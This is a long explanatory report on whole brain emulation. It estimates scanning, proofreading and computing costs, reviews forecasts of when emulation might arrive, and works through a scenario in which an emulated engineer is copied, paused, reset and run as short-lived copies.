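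Storing 1.2 zettabytes of images at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $290 billion a year. One compression program can shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without affecting how well software traces the neurons. If it did as well on a whole brain, the annual cost would fall to about $2.3 billion. The finished map would be far smaller than the images, but if the images were deleted, no one could use them to check the map for mistakes.

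Imaging time depends on the microscope's speed, so the table estimates it for several speeds, assuming a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. One microscope-year is one microscope running continuously for a year.

| Method and speed | Microscope-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy at the pace of MICrONS | 3.3 million | Measured on mouse cortex |
| Electron microscopy at 100–200 million voxels a second | 190,000–380,000 | Estimated speed of the fastest multi-beam machines |
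| Expansion microscopy at the pace of LICONN | 890,000 | Measured on mouse cortex |
| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | Hypothetical microscope |

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in electron-microscope detail, although some calculations for the human brain assume that 20 microscopes did so in four years. That figure resembles the Wellcome Trust projection that Schons reports. Scaled to a human brain, the projection is roughly 270,000 microscope-years, within the range in the second row.

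The cost of electron microscopy is very uncertain. If each machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million, needs the same amount again for maintenance and lasts three to five years, 190,000 microscope-years would cost between about $40 billion and $1.3 trillion. Keeping the total near $100 billion would require machines that cost only about $1 million each, which seems optimistic for the fastest ones available.

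Expansion microscopy looks much cheaper in the last row. To finish in one year, a project would need 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $2.8–4 billion at the price of an ExA-SPIM. Finishing in three months would take four times as many.

But no existing microscope combines that speed with the necessary detail. ExA-SPIM resolves 250 nanometres across in tissue expanded fourfold. Expanding the tissue 16-fold, as LICONN does, would improve this to about 60 nanometres, but LICONN resolves 20. Matching that would require about 50-fold expansion or better optics. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a new lens that should eventually reach between 50 and 150 nanometres, depending on how far the tissue expands. Scanning a brain in 16,000 microscope-years is therefore a target for engineers, and today's expansion method would take more than 50 times as long.

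### Workers and weeks

Before expanding the brain, technicians would divide it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. After expanding 16-fold in each dimension, each block would be 1.6 centimetres wide, and the whole brain would fill about five cubic metres.

On a rough schedule, embedding a block in gel, softening it, expanding it twice and staining it takes about 34 hours, most of it waiting. The hands-on work is about an hour and a half per block, which totals 1.8 million hours, or 900 people working full-time for a year. Several rounds of staining could raise this to about 1,500 people, and building the microscopes might take another 500 to 2,000. Robots could do much of this work, but building them would take work too.

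Extra equipment can process more blocks at once, but it doesn't make the chemicals work faster. Imaging one block would take about five days on the hypothetical fast microscope, compared with nine months on LICONN's. With enough machines to process every block at once, going from cutting to finished images would take at least about a week. Several weeks is more realistic because technicians must fix the whole brain before they cut it. Garrood and colleagues allowed at least a month for fixation in a bath, and cryoprotectant took another nine months. Fixing the brain by perfusion at death would avoid most of this delay.

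These estimates leave out proofreading, which could cost far more than everything else. At the PATHFINDER rate used for the mouse, 67,200 cubic microns an hour, a human brain would require

1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 18 billion hours

If these are hours of human work, as seems likely from the mouse figures, they add up to about nine million person-years. At $30 an hour, the work would cost about $540 billion. Proofreading would have to become more than 130 times cheaper to cost no more than the $4 billion for microscopes.

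E11 Bio's barcodes might help with a mouse brain, but a person would need the gene-carrying viruses throughout the brain before death, so the barcodes couldn't be added to a brain already in storage. A scan for a few billion dollars therefore depends on tracing software that needs almost no human correction and on a microscope that doesn't exist yet.

### What the scan might leave out

The team might discover after the scan that the emulation needs something nobody recorded, such as a receptor that the technicians hadn't labelled. They might be able to stain the expanded tissue again, but not if earlier processing had removed or damaged the molecule they needed, and they couldn't start over because the donor has no second brain to scan.

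Labelling more molecules reduces this risk but takes more time. If one round of staining and imaging could show five proteins, recording 20 would take four rounds. Even on the hypothetical fast microscope, that would raise the imaging time from 16,000 to 64,000 microscope-years, and the brain has far more than 20 kinds of protein.

Animal experiments could show which molecular markers matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording the electrical activity of neurons in living animals, then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors in the same neurons. Researchers would look for the smallest set of markers that predicts how the synapses behave. If a few receptors predicted synapse behavior as well as 20 did, the human scan could leave out the others.

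Good predictions for individual synapses might still miss something that memory requires. A harder test would be to teach a mouse a route through a maze, preserve and scan its brain, and see whether the emulation could follow the route. If it couldn't, researchers could repeat the experiment with more markers, although the fault might lie in the model rather than the scan. The mice would add little imaging time, since scanning a hundred mouse brains would take less than 4 per cent as long as scanning one human brain at the same speed.

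Results from mice might not fully apply to people. Shapson-Coe and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much the fine wiring of the cortex varies from person to person, and the relevant molecules may vary too. Tests on monkeys and on living human tissue removed during surgery could reveal some of the differences before anyone scans a whole human brain.

A preserved brain could stay in storage while this work continued. Garrood and colleagues cite earlier research in which antibodies still recognised proteins in fixed brain sections after more than 20 years at −20 °C. Their own study didn't test long-term storage, and cold storage can't restore molecules that were lost before or during fixation.

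## Running one human brain

If someone had a complete map of a human brain, the size of the computer needed to run it would depend mainly on how much detail the model had to keep. Nobody knows how much that is, so Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop, and estimated the computing requirements for most of them.

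| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 30 megabytes | Unknown |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes, and the state of each synapse | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ (as printed) |
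| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10 petabytes | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also transmitters and other small molecules | 1,000 petabytes | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10,000 petabytes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins are joined together | 100,000 petabytes | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they are in the cell | 1 million petabytes | 10³⁰ |
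| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

In the workshop's informal poll, the consensus was that emulation would need levels 4 to 6 on this scale. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, but that most of the work could move to levels 4 and 5 once builders understood the basics. Level 6 needs millions of times as much computing as level 4, so even the consensus leaves a wide range of computing requirements.

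Some of these figures contain errors. The level 4 total is given as 10¹⁸, but its entries (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. The level 5 total may be ten times too high, since the table allows 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies by 10,000 steps a second. An appendix also gives the storage for a compartment model as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, when its assumptions give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range, which makes the uncertainty about storage look far greater than it was.

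### Why the newer estimate is lower

The 2025 report estimates the requirements of two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fruit fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse's resources run down with use and recover over the next few seconds. Depending on the model, a human brain would take up about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The more detailed one would need this many operations a second:

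86 billion neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, although each needs only eight operations per time step, with 10,000 steps per second.

The total is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's level 5, even though both models include ion channels. The main reason is that the roadmap assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, which is enough to give every synapse its own. The newer model has 4.3 × 10¹¹ compartments and represents each synapse with a short formula. The total is therefore close to the corrected figure for level 4.

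The lower number assumes five compartments per neuron, and nobody has shown that five are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. With 500 per neuron, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulators, the brain's supporting cells and all long-term learning.

### Moving the data

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could hold the more detailed model but would run it at about one-eighth the speed of a living brain, even if it sustained its full speed. Its speed rating is for high-precision arithmetic, and it would be faster at the lower precision a brain model could probably use.

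The AI company xAI's Colossus cluster, as first assembled with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would provide only half the speed the model needs. Its theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second exceeds the requirement, but nearly all of that speed comes from circuits built to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. AI training consists mostly of such multiplications, but a brain model can't use those circuits because its connections are scattered. Without them, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second.

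Arithmetic isn't the worst problem, however. A conventional simulation updates every synapse at every step, so the chips have to fetch each synapse's data from memory 10,000 times a second. At 16 bytes per synapse, that comes to

170 trillion × 16 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second

An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. The number of chips required therefore depends on which task is being counted:

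| Task | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Holding 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Doing the arithmetic | 209,000 |
| Reading the synapses at every step | 9 million |

Careful programming might reduce the last figure tenfold, but it would still be the largest. The gap has grown as hardware has improved. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has risen about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over a decade, those rates give increases of about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

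### How many chips per emulation?

Most of that reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so at nearly every step a given synapse has received no spike and its state just drifts back towards rest along a known curve. An *event-driven* program ignores the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates all the drift since the last one in a single operation costing about 100 arithmetic steps. If each neuron fires once a second, the synapses need

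170 trillion × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

which is 800 times less than before. The total falls by only about 44 times, because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. Passing spikes between chips would use up some of the saving, and nobody has measured how much at this scale.

Memory capacity then becomes the main limit, since the machine has to store every synapse, active or not. Simulating long-term learning roughly doubles the data per synapse, because the program has to record each synapse's recent activity. That brings the total to about 5 petabytes.

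A 2026 estimate puts the requirement for one emulation running at normal human speed at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. The lower figures are possible only if builders compress the model:

| Compression | Memory | Chips at 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 petabytes | 62,500 |
| Half precision, except for learning variables | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 |
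| Half precision for most variables | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| The same, with moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 |
| The same, with heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |

The estimate rounds the last three rows down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Half precision stores a number in 16 bits instead of 32, which leaves about three significant digits. That is probably enough for a synapse's momentary state, but slow learning adds up many tiny changes, and rounding to three digits would erase some of them.

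Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses. Reducing the data from 3.5 petabytes to 2 requires removing more than 40 per cent of it, and reducing it to 1 requires removing more than 70 per cent. Synapses vary greatly in strength, so deleting the weakest might do little immediate harm, but nobody has tested this on a biologically detailed brain model. Pruning also conflicts with learning, because experience can't strengthen a synapse that the builders have deleted.

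Reading data from the chips' memory could also remain a problem. Even with event-driven updates, the chips would have to move about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second. At full speed 3,600 H100s could do that, but chips reading from scattered locations reach only 10 to 30 per cent of full speed, which raises the number needed to between 12,000 and 36,000. If neurons fired three times a second on average, that number would triple. For the model assumed here, an estimate of 40,000 chips is therefore much better supported than one of 10,000. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed.

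Renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $40,000 an hour, and renting 40,000 costs $80,000. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to about 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

Running the emulation faster than a human brain is also difficult. With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need at least 11 millionths of a second to update them. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 millionths of a second, which leaves at most nine for communication. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 millionths of a second, less than the updates alone take. More chips would shorten the calculation, but signals would still need time to cross the network at every step.

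### Simulations at human scale

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain exist. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran one with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, though one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. The connections would have taken too much memory to store, so his program regenerated them from a rule whenever it needed them. This method works only for invented wiring, because no rule could regenerate the wiring of a particular person.

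In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues in Japan simulated a human-sized cerebellum. Their model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses and ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer. The team took the thickness of each layer and the density of each cell type from anatomical studies, then connected neurons at random, with probabilities that depended on distance. When they tested a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, the activity of the main output cells stayed within the range seen in animals.

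In the largest attempt at a whole human brain, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. They estimated the density of neurons from an MRI scan with voxels three millimetres wide, each of which would contain nearly two million neurons on average. They estimated the probability that any two voxels were connected from another kind of MRI, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of axons. According to Schons, the person scanned was one of the researchers.

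The simulation therefore had a real person's large-scale anatomy, but the connections between individual neurons were chosen at random. It had about 560 synapses per neuron, while Schons puts the real number at five to ten times that. Each chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 224 terabytes, which was far too little to hold the full number of synapses at 16 bytes each.

The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, and Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity. Its output correlated with brain scans across the cortex at 0.75, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the team had adjusted the model to match such scans. More interestingly, after training, the model could partly predict how people would rate the emotional content of pictures (a correlation of 0.655).

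These projects show that engineers can run a network the size of a human brain. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, all of them are simulations, since none has the connections of an actual brain. Running an accurate scan would be harder because the computer would have to store all of the wiring.

### The rules for learning

A brain's electrical activity fades or moves on within seconds. A conversation can affect what someone does the next day only if it leaves a lasting change, and most such changes are in the synapses. A model with frozen synapses might follow a sentence to the end, because traces of the earlier words would remain in its activity. An hour later, the model would retain no trace of the sentence. Its memory would be more impaired than that of most people with severe amnesia, who can often still learn new skills.

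To learn, the emulation needs the right update rules for its synapses and cells. The simplest well-known example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If Δt is the time from the arriving spike to the receiving neuron's own spike, the synapse's strength *w* changes by

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative

A synapse therefore gets stronger if it was active just before its target fired, and weaker if it was active just after. *A* sets the size of the change, and *τ* sets how quickly it shrinks as the time between spikes grows, typically over tens of milliseconds.

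Experiments show that this rule is incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it misses effects that depend on how fast a neuron fires or whether its spikes come in bursts. Better rules account for several spikes at once or model the calcium that enters the synapse. They can reproduce the results of particular laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. Over longer periods, learning also depends on which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes. Synapses also appear and disappear over days and weeks.

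Researchers would need many measurements of how neurons of known type and state change after receiving particular inputs for a particular time. These are hard to get because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be examined only once. To get around this, researchers could grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way and preserve them at different times. The neurons take one to three months to mature. At a rough estimate, a million measurements would cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, or how well neurons in a dish represent those in a brain.

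The alternative is to calculate the rules from the chemistry. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated one chain of reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one node of a computing cluster. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more reactions, so this approach would currently cost thousands of times more per measurement than growing cells. It might become competitive if better algorithms could skip most of the molecular detail.

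Either way, researchers might need to do much of the work only once. People probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules that change it, so most of the results from one set of experiments could apply to everyone. Genetic differences would still require some adjustment.

An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first. It would start with the right wiring, and people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that ordinary signalling tolerates some error. Learning and mood seem more sensitive to chemistry. Benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, some antidepressants change emotional responses, and lack of sleep interferes with storing what was learned during the day. By analogy, the emulation might gradually become like the same person after years on a drug, with the old memories but a different temperament and different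 habits of learning. Nobody has an emulation to test this on, and the analogy is imperfect because these drugs affect immediate signalling as well as learning.

Even tiny errors could matter if they all pushed in the same direction. Suppose that a mistake in the rules made some synapses lose an extra 1 per cent of their strength each day. After a week they would still have 93 per cent of the correct strength, and testers might notice nothing. After a year they would have

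0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6 per cent

Real brains have mechanisms that keep synapses within a normal range, and an emulation that included them might correct some of the drift. But testers would still need long trials to find such errors, and after a destructive scan they would have no living original to compare with the emulation.

### When might it happen?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a given budget could buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. They used two trends in speed per dollar, which was increasing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

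| Level | $1 million, slower trend | $1 million, faster trend | $1 billion, slower trend | $1 billion, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |

From this they concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. These dates assume that scanning and neuroscience are ready in time.

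The slower trend has been about right. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 cost around $100 million and did 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10 million per dollar. The 2025 report gives $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, and at that price El Capitan delivers 2.9 billion per dollar. That is a 290-fold improvement over about 16 years, or a factor of ten every 6.5 years. On the faster trend, $1 billion should have bought 10²² operations a second by 2022. At El Capitan's rate it buys about 3 × 10¹⁸, less than a three-thousandth of that. The slower trend's date for level 4 was accurate to within a few years for the printed total of 10¹⁸. Correcting that total to 10¹⁹ moves the date to about 2029.

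The roadmap was less accurate about what would hold the field back. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, and thought that computing power and money for scanning were the most likely limits on large-scale work. Their milestones included a complete emulation of a simple animal such as the roundworm, and then one of an insect or snail that could learn. Eighteen years later nobody has reached either milestone, although computers have been powerful enough for both the whole time. Modellers have instead lacked measurements of how neurons and synapses behave. The roadmap recognised this problem but did not estimate when it would be solved.

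In 2023 Schons found emulating a human brain absurd, but now thinks it likely "in the next few decades", with the first models of simple organisms such as flies or fish larvae possible within years. Schons changed position mostly because of progress in expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated tracing. The forecast assumes that this progress continues and somebody pays to turn neuroscience into an industrial operation. Better scanning doesn't supply the update rules, so these advances are stronger evidence for an earlier human wiring map than for an earlier human emulation.

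The only one of these forecasts to give probabilities comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model generates 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for each uncertain quantity. In each future, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date depends on the level of detail required (centred on level 5), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a trend in computing that eventually flattens out. Serious scanning research begins between 2014 and 2044 and takes about ten years. Neuroscience starts at the same time, but with a much wider spread of possible dates.

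The model's median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives before 2053 in a quarter of the futures, after 2080 in another quarter, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. These figures count only the futures in which emulation arrives. Hardware never becomes good enough in 20 per cent of all futures. With a different set of historical computing data, the median moves to 2059, but the share in which hardware is never good enough rises to 51 per cent. Sandberg warns that the results largely restate the author's guesses. The model also leaves out advanced AI, which might arrive first and speed up the research.

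Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If emulation needs computing power nearer the 2025 report's 10¹⁹ operations a second than the 10²² of level 5, hardware would be ready sooner and neuroscience would more often come last. Sandberg points out that working emulations of smaller animals would give years of warning if hardware were the limit, but if neuroscience were the limit, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which the field seemed to be stuck. In that case, there might already be enough computers to run a great many copies of the first person scanned.

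## One emulated worker stored as a file

Suppose that people can scan a brain and run it as software, and an engineering firm emulates one of its bridge designers, Nadia. The rest of this scenario uses the sizes and prices from the previous section.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, Nadia's file holds her current state *x*, and the program that runs her applies the rule *f* to it about 10,000 times a second. Copying her means duplicating *x*, pausing her means not applying *f* for a while, resetting her means going back to an earlier *x*, and speeding her up means applying *f* more often. None of this requires understanding how she designs a bridge. Editing her means changing *x* or *f*, which is much harder to do well.

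*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) separates the benefits of being software in a similar way. Any digital mind can run faster on better hardware and can be copied as long as there is enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly all the other advantages depend on how easily someone can modify the mind.

### Copying, sending and storing her

A human emulation that can learn needs somewhere around 4 petabytes. Over a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second, sending Nadia's file would take

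4 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 10¹¹ bytes a second = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expects robots of every kind to travel this way instead of by plane. Nadia's transfer would take 11 hours, about as long as a flight from London to Los Angeles. Over a one-gigabit home connection it would take a year, so posting 200 large hard drives would be quicker. If the destination already had an older copy of her, the firm could send only the changes. If 1 per cent of the file had changed, this would take about seven minutes on the faster link.

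Running a copy costs far more than storing one. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing Nadia costs $80,000 a month. To run her, the firm must hold the same 4 petabytes in the fast memory of about 50,000 H100 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour costs $100,000 an hour, or $73 million a month. The firm could store about 900 copies for the price of running one. The Colossus cluster, as xAI first assembled it, could hold two copies in its chips' fast memory.

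No employer would pay that much for a bridge designer. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that his scenario begins only when ems are cheap enough to replace people in almost all jobs. Cheaper computing would lower all the prices in this section, but many of the ratios between them would stay the same.

Backups protect Nadia against accidents, but restoring one makes her forget whatever happened after it was made. If a fire destroys her computer and the firm restores last night's file, she forgets that day, while everyone she spoke to remembers it. If each of her 50,000 chips failed once in five years on average, one would fail about every 53 minutes, so the firm would need frequent backups just to keep her running. Each chip would save only its own 80 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds at a gigabyte a second.

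Unlike the scan that Nadia came from, these backups would include her momentary brain activity.

### Pausing and resetting her

If the program stops, Nadia has no experiences until it restarts, and she then continues in the middle of the same thought. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a medical parallel in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10 °C, stopping all communication between neurons for about an hour, and then revive the patient. Pausing Nadia requires only storage, and the pause can last as long as somebody keeps the file and a program that can read it. After a ten-year pause, though, her knowledge of building regulations would be ten years out of date and her friends would be ten years older.

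Resetting could give the firm a worker who is never tired. Sotala, following Carl Shulman, suggests saving an upload when it is rested and motivated, running it until it begins to tire, then deleting it and restarting from the saved "snapshot". Each reset also erases the upload's memory of everything since the snapshot. If the firm has a thousand unrelated drawings to check, Nadia can start each batch fresh. She can't manage a two-year construction project that way, because after every reset she would have to read notes on everything she had forgotten. If reading them took an hour of an eight-hour shift, she would lose an eighth of her working time, and the notes would keep getting longer.

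The alternative, which Sotala also mentions, is to edit out the effects of fatigue. That requires knowing which of the worker's trillions of variables make her tired and which of those also do something else. An edit that removed her need for sleep, for example, might also damage her memory.

### Running her faster or slower

Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that running an em twice as fast would double the hardware cost. In his 2012 talk, he assumed that cost stays proportional to speed up to about ten million times human speed. Brains work in parallel, so adding processors lets each one do a smaller part of the work.

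For a machine like Nadia's, the rule is only roughly right even near human speed. The firm needs 50,000 chips mainly to hold her data. If her neurons fire about once a second, 12,000 to 36,000 chips could read and write it fast enough to run her at normal speed. All 50,000 might therefore run her 1.4 to 4 times as fast for little more than the price of the extra electricity. Beyond that, the cost would start to rise with speed.

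It can't rise in proportion forever, because some work has to happen in sequence. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 99 per cent of Nadia's program can run in parallel, a thousand times as many processors make it only 91 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast.

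The speed of light also limits how fast an emulation can run. At normal speed, each step lasts 100 millionths of a second. At a thousand times that speed, light can travel only 30 metres during a step, and at ten million times, only 3 millimetres. Axons are slow, so a spike that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain can take 100 steps to cross the computer. At ten million times human speed, though, light travels only 30 centimetres in 100 steps. The top of Hanson's range therefore requires a computer not much bigger than a brain, and nobody knows how to build one that powerful.

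On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. Nadia could then do a year's calculations in under nine hours, but a one-day concrete strength test would feel like nearly three years to her unless the firm paused her or slowed her down. Hanson expects most ems to run near the speed of the people or machines they deal with. An em running 16 times as fast as a human would need a mechanical body about one-sixteenth of human height, or roughly 11 centimetres tall, for its movements to feel natural.

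Hanson also suggests running ems fast during their time off. At 480 times normal speed, 16 hours of rest take two minutes. If the computing power needed is proportional to speed, this uses the same total amount of computing as resting at a slower speed, but Nadia's colleagues hardly have to wait for her.

Running slower than human speed is supposed to be cheap, and Hanson proposes it as a form of retirement. But a slow emulation has as many synapses to store as a fast one. To address this, the firm could share one machine among a thousand retired ems, loading each from storage for one hour in every thousand. Computing would then cost $73,000 a month for each em, but storage would still cost $80,000. Slowing them further could therefore save less than half of the remaining cost, unless storage also became cheaper. At a thousandth of normal speed, a retired Nadia would experience a calendar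 year as just under nine hours.

### Training her once

According to Sotala, a human worker takes two to three decades to become productive, and raising a child in the United States to age 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Each new human engineer needs the same upbringing. With emulations, the firm can train Nadia in earthquake design once and then copy her.

If her training takes a year at normal speed, it costs about $880 million at the prices above. Split among a thousand copies, that is $880,000 each, less than the cost of running a copy for nine hours. Split among a million, it is $880 each. Hanson told io9 that one em could train as a lawyer and become "a billion copies who are all good lawyers". The training would then cost almost nothing per lawyer, but running them all would still require hardware for a billion ems.

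Each copy would also inherit the gaps in Nadia's knowledge. If she misunderstood how a certain steel joint fails, a thousand copies would all design it wrongly, and a copy checking another's work might miss the mistake.

Hanson expects minds to become fragile and less adaptable with age, so a trained copy's useful career might last about a century of subjective time by one of his estimates, or several centuries by another. The firm could keep making new copies from a file saved when Nadia was at her best, but each would lack everything she had learned since. As methods changed, the firm would have to retrain the old copy or scan somebody younger.

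### Spurs

Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a *spur*. When the task is done, the spur ends or retires. It might last only a couple of subjective hours, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book *The Age of Em*. In the book, Hanson expects most ems to be spurs.

Ending a copy after its shift saves the firm money. If Nadia works for eight hours and rests for 16, the firm pays for three hours of computing for each hour of work. A copy that starts rested, works for eight hours and then ends needs only one hour of computing for each hour of work. At today's prices, that reduces the cost of an hour's work from $300,000 to $100,000. The copy has to start from a file stored near the computer, since an 11-hour transfer would take longer than the job.

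Hanson's plumber takes this further. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each does a two-hour repair. Then 999 of them end, and one goes home to enjoy the remaining 22 hours of the day. The computer has run for

1,000 × 2 + 22 = 2,022 hours

and 2,000 of those, or 99 per cent, were work. But the plumber who wakes up the next day remembers working only two hours, and has similar memories of every day before that.

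Retiring the 999 copies at a thousandth of normal speed, instead of ending them, would take about as much computing as running one plumber at full speed. But if an employer promised every spur a retirement, another 999 would join them every day. The working copies use an average of 84 full-speed emulations' worth of computing, so after about 12 weeks the retired copies would be using more. The cost of running them would fall if computing kept getting cheaper, as Hanson expects.

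Spurs are economical only if they do the work, and a copy of Nadia with two hours left might prefer not to spend them working on bridges. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blog review, raises this objection, arguing that ems may not want a short life if they are just emulated humans. A reply on the page, apparently from Hanson, says the prediction depends more on "cultural adaptation" than on ems being unusually rational.

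Nadia might come to see an ended spur as something like an evening she can't remember after drinking too much, although less of the spur survives. The drinker still has her brain and anything else the evening left there, whereas only the spur's work remains. Still, people do sometimes accept death for the sake of others, and Sotala thinks a copied upload might accept deletion as long as other copies survived. Employers could copy only the people who felt this way, although someone who agreed before being copied might change their mind afterwards.

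### Why copies diverge and can't simply be merged

Two copies of Nadia start out identical, and they could stay identical if they received exactly the same input and their computers did every calculation in the same order with the same rounding. A comment in the forum thread *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* points out that this is hard to maintain in a large system that interacts with the world, because a tiny difference can grow into a big one. Working copies would diverge at once anyway, since the reason to have two is to give them different jobs. After a week they would have different memories and perhaps different opinions.

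Merging the two copies again would be very useful, because one Nadia would then remember both jobs. In 2012 Hanson assumed that nobody could do this in the early period he was describing. The simplest method would be to average the two files, synapse by synapse. Suppose a synapse had a strength of 1.0 when the copies split, and one copy's experience raised it to 1.4 while the other's lowered it to 0.6. The average is 1.0, which erases what both copies learned there. Adding both changes to the original strength also gives 1.0. Many synapses probably take part in more than one memory, so such conflicts would be common. A synapse that formed in one copy might also have no counterpart in the other.

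Merging may still be possible. Engineers sometimes average the weights of AI models that started from the same trained network, and the result can work well. Copies of Nadia that had run separately for an hour might also be similar enough to combine, but nobody could predict which memories would survive. Sotala mentions a different approach, in which separate minds connect while running and gradually become one, but this too is speculative.

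If copies can't merge, they can share information only the way people do. Hanson describes a software developer who designs a large program, then splits into copies that each write one part and split again for the smaller pieces. As the copies finish their parts, most of them end, until one developer remains to test the whole program. She remembers planning it and writing one small piece, but has to read the code her other copies left to understand the rest. Copies probably understand each other's notes unusually well, so this would be easier than taking over a stranger's work, but it would still take time.

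### Editing her and testing the edits

The firm can change Nadia crudely without understanding how her brain works. If the scan recorded which synapses have a certain receptor, weakening all of them would act somewhat like a drug. Sotala expects uploads to be able to imitate drugs and surgery in this way. But nobody knows which changes to her 170 trillion synapses would make her fluent in Japanese. Hanson's early ems are "a big opaque black box" for this reason, and their builders would not know how to improve them.

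Copying makes it possible to improve an emulation by trial and error. Sotala describes a mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, changing each one differently, testing them and deleting those that turn out worse. This would be better controlled than any experiment on different people, since every copy would start from the same state. The firm would still have to test each edit on several copies, because small differences between copies grow and one copy might have a bad week by chance.

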